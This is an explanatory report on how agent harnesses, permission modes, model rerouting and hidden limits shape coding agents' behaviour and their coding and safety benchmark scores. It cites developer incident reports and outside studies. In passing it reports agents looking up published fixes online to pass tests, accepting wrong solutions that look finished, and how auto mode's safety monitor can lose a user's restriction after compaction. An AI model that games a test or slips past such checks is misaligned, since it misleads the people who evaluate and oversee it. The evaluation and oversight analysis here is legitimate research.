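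Some readers also doubted Anthropic's motive. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that the company wanted to cut its own costs and was using "latency" as an excuse. Another reason, according to Cherny, was that resuming a very long idle session could use up a large part of a customer's allowance. Anthropic's report is good evidence of what the code did, but not of how much weight the company gave to each motive.

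#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in version 2.1.116. It did not name the evaluation or say whether the drop was in percentage points. It also blamed the instruction only "in combination with other prompt changes", so the figure doesn't measure how much worse the product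 became for users.

Unlike the effort change, neither of the later changes comes with any mention of a notice to users in Anthropic's report.

#### Why staff and tests missed the faults

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

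Some staff were using a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. An unrelated internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. The code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

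Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted examples that staff could reproduce.

#### The promised remedies

Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on the day of the report. It also promised to:

- have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines
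- use longer trial periods, more evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make the agent less intelligent
- make prompt changes easier to review, and apply instructions meant for one model only to that model
- improve its automated code review tool and release the better version to customers
- explain product decisions on a new X account and on GitHub.

Most of these promises concern internal work, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a follow-up. Anthropic later cut over 80% of the system prompt for newer models, which suggests that staff kept reviewing the prompt, but not that they ran the promised evaluations on every change.

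According to InfoQ, a Reddit user claimed that Anthropic had failed to remove the length limit, saying that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The words the user quoted, "short and concise", do not appear in the instruction that Anthropic said it had removed, so they probably came from another part of the prompt. Comparing versions of the prompt in an archive such as Piebald's could settle the question.

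The promises also do not include a notice in the product whenever the system prompt changes. A commenter quoted by InfoQ asked for one, saying that Anthropic had published test scores using an older prompt. Two months later, *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (Alders, 2026) made another complaint about notice, this time about version 2.1.198, released on 1 July. In that version, if the agent asked for input and the user didn't answer within 60 seconds, it could continue without an answer. According to Alders, the documentation covered this only after the release.

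### Faults that nobody reported

OpenAI ran a similar investigation six months before Anthropic's. After users complained that Codex was getting worse, a group of engineers spent a week testing possible causes. They found no single large fault, but Tibo describes several smaller problems, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model change languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that the language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

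The engineers also compared the exact tokens that OpenAI's software had sent to the model over several months. They found that a newer version added two blank-line characters around the description of the model's tools, and they concluded that this did no harm. A user could not have made the comparison because the change happened on OpenAI's server.

Developers can establish causes and dates that outsiders can't. OpenAI could trace an individual complaint to the hardware that handled it, and Anthropic could link a symptom to one release and then confirm that a fix removed it. Both companies also found that their own staff's use had been a poor guide to what users experienced. During its investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup, a stricter version of what Anthropic later promised.

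But both investigations began with complaints, and people complain only about what they notice. Users notice when an agent freezes, forgets or switches to Korean, but most would not notice if a harness change made it slightly less likely to mention a failed test. Neither company's account can rule out such faults or be used to estimate how common they are.

The three changes in Anthropic's report also came too late to explain some complaints. Nolan describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, which found that Claude Code had begun to read less before editing files. This shift started in late February, before the earliest of the changes. Cherny replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning but had not reduced it. Another possible cause is "adaptive thinking", which Anthropic introduced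 in early February and which lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason. The April report does not discuss it.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work even with reasoning effort set to maximum. The lower default effort cannot explain that, but the reasoning bug might.

### Permission modes and changed defaults

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic documents in detail.

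| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploration, but normally no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Ordinary edits in the working folder, and other actions that a second model allows |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
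| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Claude Code starts a terminal session in the mode specified in the launch command. If the command doesn't specify one, it uses the mode set in the settings files, and if none is set there, it uses the built-in default. A user who has never chosen a mode therefore gets a different one whenever Anthropic changes the default.

#### How auto mode became the default

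Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview that developers had to enable themselves. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July and announced on 7 August that it would become the default a week later for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In late October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

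Anthropic told users about the change through the blog post, the one-time notice in the terminal, and a card in the code editor VS Code that stayed until the user dismissed it. People who had saved a different mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic delayed the change for customers on Enterprise plans and promised to tell their administrators first. Users got much better notice of this change than of the length limit.

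Anthropic argued that the new default was also safer, because users approved 97% of permission requests and were probably not reading many of them. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell as sessions went on, to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

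The gap is large, but the testers had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment and may have been less careful than real users. The study also counted only dangerous commands, not the harmless but unwanted work that Milco complained about. An agent may do more of that work when its harness discourages it from asking questions.

#### Flags, plans and company policies

Developers often use feature flags, switches they can change from their servers without releasing new software. During its 2025 investigation, the Codex team removed over 60 of these flags and was working on removing 80 more.

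In Claude Code, flags have affected permissions in ways that users would struggle to predict. Until version 2.1.302, a script that ran Claude Code without naming a mode could start it in auto mode if Claude Code did not fetch Anthropic's flags. This could happen when the user had turned off telemetry, which reports usage to the developer, so a privacy setting could change which actions needed approval.

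Users can also change the mode when they approve a plan the agent presents, by choosing either to switch to auto mode or to review each edit. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the auto mode option becomes one that turns off further prompts, labeled as such in capital letters. The keyboard shortcut is easier to get wrong, because Shift+Tab normally moves to the next mode but approves the plan at this prompt.

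An approval can also change the model. Anthropic's `opusplan` setting uses Opus for planning, then switches to the smaller Sonnet model to carry out the work. Users have to select this setting, so the switch isn't hidden from them, but a colleague reviewing the result might not know that a different model from the one that planned the work wrote the code.

Organisations can set the mode for their employees through managed settings, which override personal ones. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Administrators can also ban auto mode. In current versions, a session already running in auto mode leaves it when the new policy arrives, and the terminal displays a message. Before version 2.1.251, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended, so an auditor who checked only the policy could have wrongly concluded that no session was still using auto mode.

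A software project can contain a settings file too. Anthropic does not let this file turn on auto mode, presumably because a project downloaded from a stranger could then reduce the user's control. But if the file contains that setting, Claude Code ignores both it and the user's own saved choice, and uses the built-in default. Since that default is now usually auto, a user who had saved Manual could apparently still start in auto mode.

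Even the right settings file may not show which rules apply. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow very broad classes of command, such as any Python program, so that its second model can check those commands. It restores the rules when the session leaves auto mode and never edits the file.

Compaction can also affect permissions. If a user in auto mode writes "don't push", the second model, which checks the agent's actions, treats that as a reason to block any attempt to upload code to a shared repository. It rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing the instruction as a rule. Anthropic warns that the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message. The agent and the second model could then lose the instruction at the same time.

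### Requests switched to another model

Sometimes the user selects one model and another answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking abilities, for suspicious activity and send high-risk ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors can also reroute legitimate security work.

OpenAI began switching models before all its products could display a notice to users. When it wrote the page, only an early test version of the Codex terminal program did so, and OpenAI expected to add notices elsewhere within days. In a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company also said it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex.

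In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reports that Codex suddenly became slower and "got very different feeling" on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had completed a response. The log doesn't show the reason for the switch, but it matches OpenAI's description of the process, including its statement that request logs name the model that answered.

Anthropic built more visible switching into its Fable models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated checks look for certain kinds of request, such as building malware, much biology research and some AI model development. If the checks block a request, the app usually runs it again on an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic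 switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, so text that a coding agent's user has never seen can trigger a switch to another model. The notice identifies the new model, but the user may have to work out which part of the context caused the block.

When a model refuses a request, Anthropic's API does not switch to another model by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can name a replacement model in the request; otherwise, they receive the refusal. Inspect, an evaluation harness from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, gives evaluators the same choice.

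That choice affects published scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable answered itself and 17.6% of those that the checks diverted to Opus 4.8, for an overall score of 22.0%. If the overall score is a simple average across tasks, Opus handled about 15% of them. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch alone may not explain the gap. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

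When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's help with advanced AI development in a way that users could not see. The model still answered, but Anthropic made its answers less useful, although it had written in April, "We never intentionally degrade our models." *Behold Mythos!* quotes Anthropic's safety documentation, according to which the possible methods included modifying the prompt, altering the model's internal activity and making small changes to its weights.

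Anthropic disclosed the policy in only one paragraph of a 319-page document and did not plan to tell users when it affected their requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended it as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected strongly, and within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. It now switches these requests to Opus 5 and notifies the user.

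Of that document's methods, prompt modification most resembles what a harness does, but the document describes it as part of Anthropic's safeguards, not the program on the user's computer, so a recording of the outgoing request would not have captured it. Until Anthropic replaced the hidden limits, an outside tester who gave Fable 5 this kind of work could not have told from the answer alone whether the model was working at full capability.

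## Experiments on capability scores under different harnesses

Anthropic tested individual lines in its system prompt by changing the text while keeping the model fixed. Outside researchers have done the same with whole harnesses. Their results range from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 30 points between two harnesses. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of models, harnesses and tasks.

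Many of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and its fix counts only if it passes the project's tests.

### A grid of three models and three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the harness often matters more than the model, tested the idea with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They chose these models because all three had nearly the same score on a public coding leaderboard. They then built three harnesses:

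- The minimal harness appends every step to the conversation, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool.
- The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failed tools.
- The full harness also checks the agent's work at each step, looks for repeated loops and can return the agent to an earlier checkpoint.

Each model attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each harness. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over the two runs.

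| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

#### Dividing up the variance

The score $B_{ij}$ of model $i$ in harness $j$ is the sum of four parts:

$$B_{ij} = \mu + m_i + h_j + g_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, 58.1. The term $m_i$ is the model's average minus the overall average, and $h_j$ is the harness's average minus the overall average. The interaction, $g_{ij}$, is the part of the score that the other three terms don't account for. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the first three terms add up to 63.2. The model scored 65.5, so the interaction is 2.3 points.

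The variance of each part measures how much it contributes to the spread of scores. The harness averages are 4.9 points below the overall average, 0.1 below and 5.1 above, and the mean of these squared differences, the variance, is 16.7. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the models and 1.8 for the interaction. In this grid, the harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variance and the model for 3%.

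Zhang and colleagues give a different headline figure, that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. They calculated the variance across harnesses for each model separately and averaged the three results, then did the same across models for each harness. Both averages include the interaction:

$$\frac{16.67 + 1.81}{0.56 + 1.81} = \frac{18.48}{2.37} \approx 7.8$$

The ratio therefore doesn't compare the effect of the harness alone with the effect of the model alone. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30, so including the interaction makes the harness look less dominant. But 30 is not a better estimate, because its denominator is so small that a few more solved tasks could change the ratio greatly.

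Either ratio also depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues selected similar models and deliberately different harnesses, including a minimal one with no retries or compaction, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Without the minimal harness, the average gain from the weaker to the stronger harness falls from 10 points to 5. The ratio of 7.8 falls to 3.3, or to 4.5 with a variance formula that corrects for the small number of harnesses. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their ratio is universal, and they limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability.

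The improvement from the minimal to the full harness is probably real. All three models gained between 8.5 and 13 points, and both runs showed the same pattern. In the logs from the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then used up their 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else, which may explain the lower scores.

#### The ranking reversals

The grid also has six ranking reversals, in which one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in a second. Zhang and colleagues count these out of nine comparisons, but a grid of this size allows at most six, because two models can finish in only two orders and so must finish in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses. If the order of the models in each harness were random, six reversals would still occur 47% of the time (17 of 36 cases).

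Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved harness, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculate that even a test with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point gap between two harnesses only about four times in five. The models in this grid were 2.5 to 5 points apart within each harness, on 100 tasks. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that the harness changes which model is best.

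### Swapping the harness or repeating the run

An agent's score varies somewhat between runs of the same setup because the model's output is partly random. According to Liu and Han, an earlier study ran one setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found spreads of up to 6 points. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same one.

The experiment covered seven models and three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness that gives the model a shell and no other tools. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Each harness scored highest with at least one model, and none led on average.

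When only one of two harnesses solved a task, the difference also looked like chance. Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of the two harnesses solved a task in each of two runs. In 5 of those cases, the same harness solved it both times.

A larger set of 445 tasks gave tighter limits on the differences between harnesses. Averaged over four models, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 2 points. Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve single-model comparisons. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses.

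They traced much of that gap to a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although the increase was not quite statistically significant.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

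Internet access also mattered. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they looked up the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded these early runs and blocked the internet for the rest of the study. If a published score is reported without saying whether the agent had internet access, readers can't tell whether the agent fixed the bugs or copied the answers.

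The repeated runs in the grid by Zhang and colleagues varied surprisingly little compared with these results. If 6% of outcomes change between runs, which is at the low end of what Liu and Han found, the scores of two runs on 100 tasks will typically differ by about two points. None of the nine pairs of runs in the grid differed by more than one point, so the grid may understate how much scores vary by chance.

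### Similar scores at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in scores. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved between 48% and 50% of tasks, depending on the harness. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, but the 95% interval for that gap was 0 to 18 points. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt, so their results leave out most of the effect of different hidden instructions.

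They found that with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens for each solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000.

The figure for Goose is hard to believe. It works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or fewer than 800 for each of Goose's 18 turns. A harness normally resends the conversation on every call, and Liu and Han found that OpenCode's system prompt and tool descriptions alone take 7,000 tokens. The figure probably covers only part of Goose's usage. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but they treat the ratio as sound. They took the OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK figures from the same kind of record, and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK.

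Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the vendor's prices. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But a harness that sends fewer of these tokens per call isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

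Harnesses with similar scores can also fail in different ways. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands-SDK ended 14 of its 100 runs by accepting a plausible but wrong solution. By their classification, Goose and OpenCode never did this. Goose more often stopped without a solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These differences matter to anyone supervising an agent, because a wrong answer that looks finished is harder to catch than an admission of failure.

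### Thirty-five releases with one model

Users of a product don't usually choose a harness for each task, but they do receive updates, sometimes without noticing. To test the effect of updates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, attempting each task twice.

The share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. It showed no significant trend over time (Spearman correlation 0.21, p = 0.23), and one of the earliest releases had the peak of 39%. Token use rose by 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, though Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this "nearly double".

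Part of the increase came from an initial prompt that grew by about 8%, and more came from an 18% rise in the number of model calls. The two effects compound because the harness resends the prompt with every call.

Some of the changes were abrupt. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presented tool output to the model. Both changes had passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software worked but not how many tokens the agent used.

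The updates in the study may still have been useful. With only 100 attempts per release, a gradual improvement of a few points would be hard to detect. Some of the new code added features that SWE-bench Verified doesn't test, such as support for more languages in the interface. But users had no good reason to assume that a newer release would fix more bugs.

### When the harness makes a large difference

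#### Generic and specialised harnesses

Some of the largest gaps come from comparing a generic harness with one designed for the task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a generalist harness with the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, a specialised harness called CORE-Agent beat the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised harness won 11 of 12. Zhang and colleagues quote leaderboard scores on that smaller version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the generalist one.

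Even a specialised harness can understate what a model can do. In late 2025 the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* listed the model at 33.3% on CORE-Bench Hard in the generalist harness and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 77.8%, according to the leaderboard's page for that harness. The leaderboard's team spent three days checking the result, as they explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They also found grading errors, and once these were corrected, the model succeeded at nearly all of the tasks, so they declared the benchmark solved.

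Claude Code did not help every model. The leaderboard lists the older Claude Opus 4.1 at 51.1% in CORE-Agent and 42.2% in Claude Code. These percentages imply a test of 45 tasks, so the drop is four tasks and could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 improved by 16 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

In tests of web browsing, which harness worked better also depended on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. They also report a ninefold difference in cost between two runs with nearly the same accuracy, but those runs used different models as well as different harnesses.

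#### Tasks outside coding

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses, using five models, on general research questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. One harness was a simple agent loop. Another had the model write a plan before carrying it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all running the same model.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the planner, actor and rater harness. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study, but it excludes attempts affected by a software fault. When those attempts were counted as failures, the largest gap for Opus on these questions was 14 points.

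Unlike the other two harnesses, the simple loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The 28-point difference therefore reflects both the tools and how the harness organised the work. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% when it wrote a plan first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. Opus did about equally well in both. The organisation of the work can therefore affect scores, but this comparison doesn't support a general effect of 28 points.

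Starace predicted before running the study that more capable models would depend less on the harness. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus gained at least as much as the smaller models. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a harness that makes a model plan may help more in this study than in normal use.

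#### Tight limits and weaker models

Comparing whole harnesses rarely shows which part caused a difference. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a single harness whose parts they could change one at a time. They tested 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. The models were three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5.

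One experiment tested four ways of shortening a long conversation against a baseline with no shortening, where the run ended once the conversation no longer fit in the context window. The table shows how many points the four methods gained on average over the baseline.

| Benchmark | 32,000-token limit | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
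| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Without shortening, 79% of the SWE-bench Verified runs overflowed at the smallest context limit and 9% at the largest. Shortening the conversation helped mainly by keeping the agent from being cut off before it could edit and test the code. The shortening methods differed much less from one another than from no shortening. A tool that let the model retrieve deleted output did not improve results, mostly because the models rarely used it.

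These scores measure only whether the agent finishes the task. Chen's *Governance Decay* tested whether an agent still obeys the user's restrictions after compaction.

Planning tools mainly helped the weakest model. When the harness kept a written plan and showed it to Nemotron-3 30B at every turn, the model solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 13.6%. Without the plan, more than two thirds of its runs ended before it edited anything. For Nemotron-3 550B, the plan cut costs by about 30% and lowered the score by 2 points, largely because the model checked its work less after editing.

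Results also changed when Fan and colleagues removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files and left the models with only a shell. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Model | Full set of tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 |

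The smallest model kept trying to call tools that no longer existed. Mistral often stopped without editing a file, but it scored higher on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks with the shell alone. Model size therefore doesn't fully predict which models need the harness.

On a test of 500 tasks, Mistral scores 3 points higher than Nemotron-3 550B with the full set of tools but 24 points lower with only a shell. This is much better evidence of a ranking reversal than the grid from Zhang and colleagues.

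#### Why other studies find so little

Liu and Han tested established harnesses with fairly large context windows, and most of their models could work well through a shell. Under those conditions, the harness has fewer serious problems to fix. Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by at most one task when they removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its shell or used a release from a year earlier.

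Very easy tests can also hide differences between harnesses. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists scores between 96% and 97% for the top three models, which leaves almost no room for a better harness to raise them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses on most of the larger task set that Liu and Han used. These scores would be a poor guide to how much the harness matters on tasks the model often fails.

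Some very large score differences may come from how researchers connect a harness to a test. Liu and Han describe a study, Claw-SWE-bench, in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of them scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A poor connection can make a model look incapable, even if the harness works well for its usual users.

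### One harness for every model, or several

If every model in a comparison runs in the same harness, a company can't raise its model's position on a leaderboard by pairing it with better software. Zhang and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, recommends the mini-SWE-agent harness for comparing models. The top three scores that Vals AI lists all come from that harness.

Product harnesses are awkward for this purpose because they change often and the developer's servers may add text that an evaluator can't see. Liu and Han recorded the Claude Code version for every run, but the versions ranged from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 during the study. Claude Code also connected directly to Claude models but used a compatibility layer for other companies' models. An open harness with few instructions is easier to freeze, inspect and run again.

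But using the same harness doesn't make the comparison neutral. Fan and colleagues found that a shell-only harness can suit one model and badly handicap another. Their harness was not mini-SWE-agent, and Liu and Han found no general disadvantage from mini-SWE-agent with newer models. An evaluator would still need to check whether the harness handicaps each model tested. Training can make the problem worse. Liu and Han cite another study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to a different one.

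The harness also affects how far apart the models appear. In the grid from Zhang and colleagues, the best and worst models differ by 2.5 points in the improved harness and 5 points in the full one. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses could mislead readers about how close the models are, even if every score were accurate.

The main objection to a locked harness is that most people don't use it. A programmer who pays for Claude Code, or a company deciding whether to deploy it, wants to know how well Claude works in that product. A score from mini-SWE-agent can measure the model fairly and still poorly predict how the product will perform.

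The effect of a harness varies from case to case, so an evaluator can't assume that a product harness will or won't raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared how long a task models could handle in those two products and in the simpler harnesses that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, normally uses. Claude Code did not improve the result for Opus 4.5, nor did Codex for GPT-5. On CORE-Bench Hard, however, Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points.

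Zhang and colleagues instead propose a factorial design, in which the evaluator runs several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and reports how much of the difference comes from the model, the harness and the interaction between them. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. One harness could be a locked one that the evaluator fully understands, and the other the product that customers use. This would help with both questions, although it would not reveal the hidden parts of the product.

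A factorial test costs more because each extra harness requires another set of runs. Small tests can still be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on all 1,800 attempts in their grid. Harder tests can cost much more. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000, and they decided not to run it.

If an evaluator can't run a full grid, Starace recommends trying at least one other harness to see whether the score changes much. Liu and Han recommend repeating the original run as well. Without a repeat, the evaluator can't tell how much of the change came from the harness. Zhang and colleagues want a disclosure card published with every score, because anyone checking the result later will need to know exactly which harnesses the evaluator used.

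## Experiments on safety scores under different harnesses

Developers publish safety scores as well as coding scores. They usually get the safety scores by sending questions straight to a model without a harness, although customers use the model inside one.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a score from testing a model alone can't establish how the product behaves. They write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffolding and $C$ is the setting in which people use it. Their example is two medical assistants built on the same model, which a test of $M$ alone can't distinguish. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies.

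The argument is sound, but it shows only that two products can differ. Experiments are needed to measure by how much. The researchers who made the argument ran a small experiment with 180 transcripts, in which a prompt telling models to help users check the models' answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

### The same questions through three scaffolds

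In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. BBQ measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA measures whether it repeats common misconceptions. A third benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, and checks whether the model refuses only the harmful ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

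Each model answered the questions in a direct call and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate worker call and combines the results in a final call.

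Gringras pre-registered the study, filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 2 points as negligible. The table shows the percentage of safe answers. The bottom row covers all 60,112 scored answers.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 64.2 |
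| Sycophancy | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| All four | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

Safety scores under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool in only 24% of the runs with usable records. The scaffold called the model again only if it used a tool, so in the other runs the model answered in one call, much as it would have without a scaffold.

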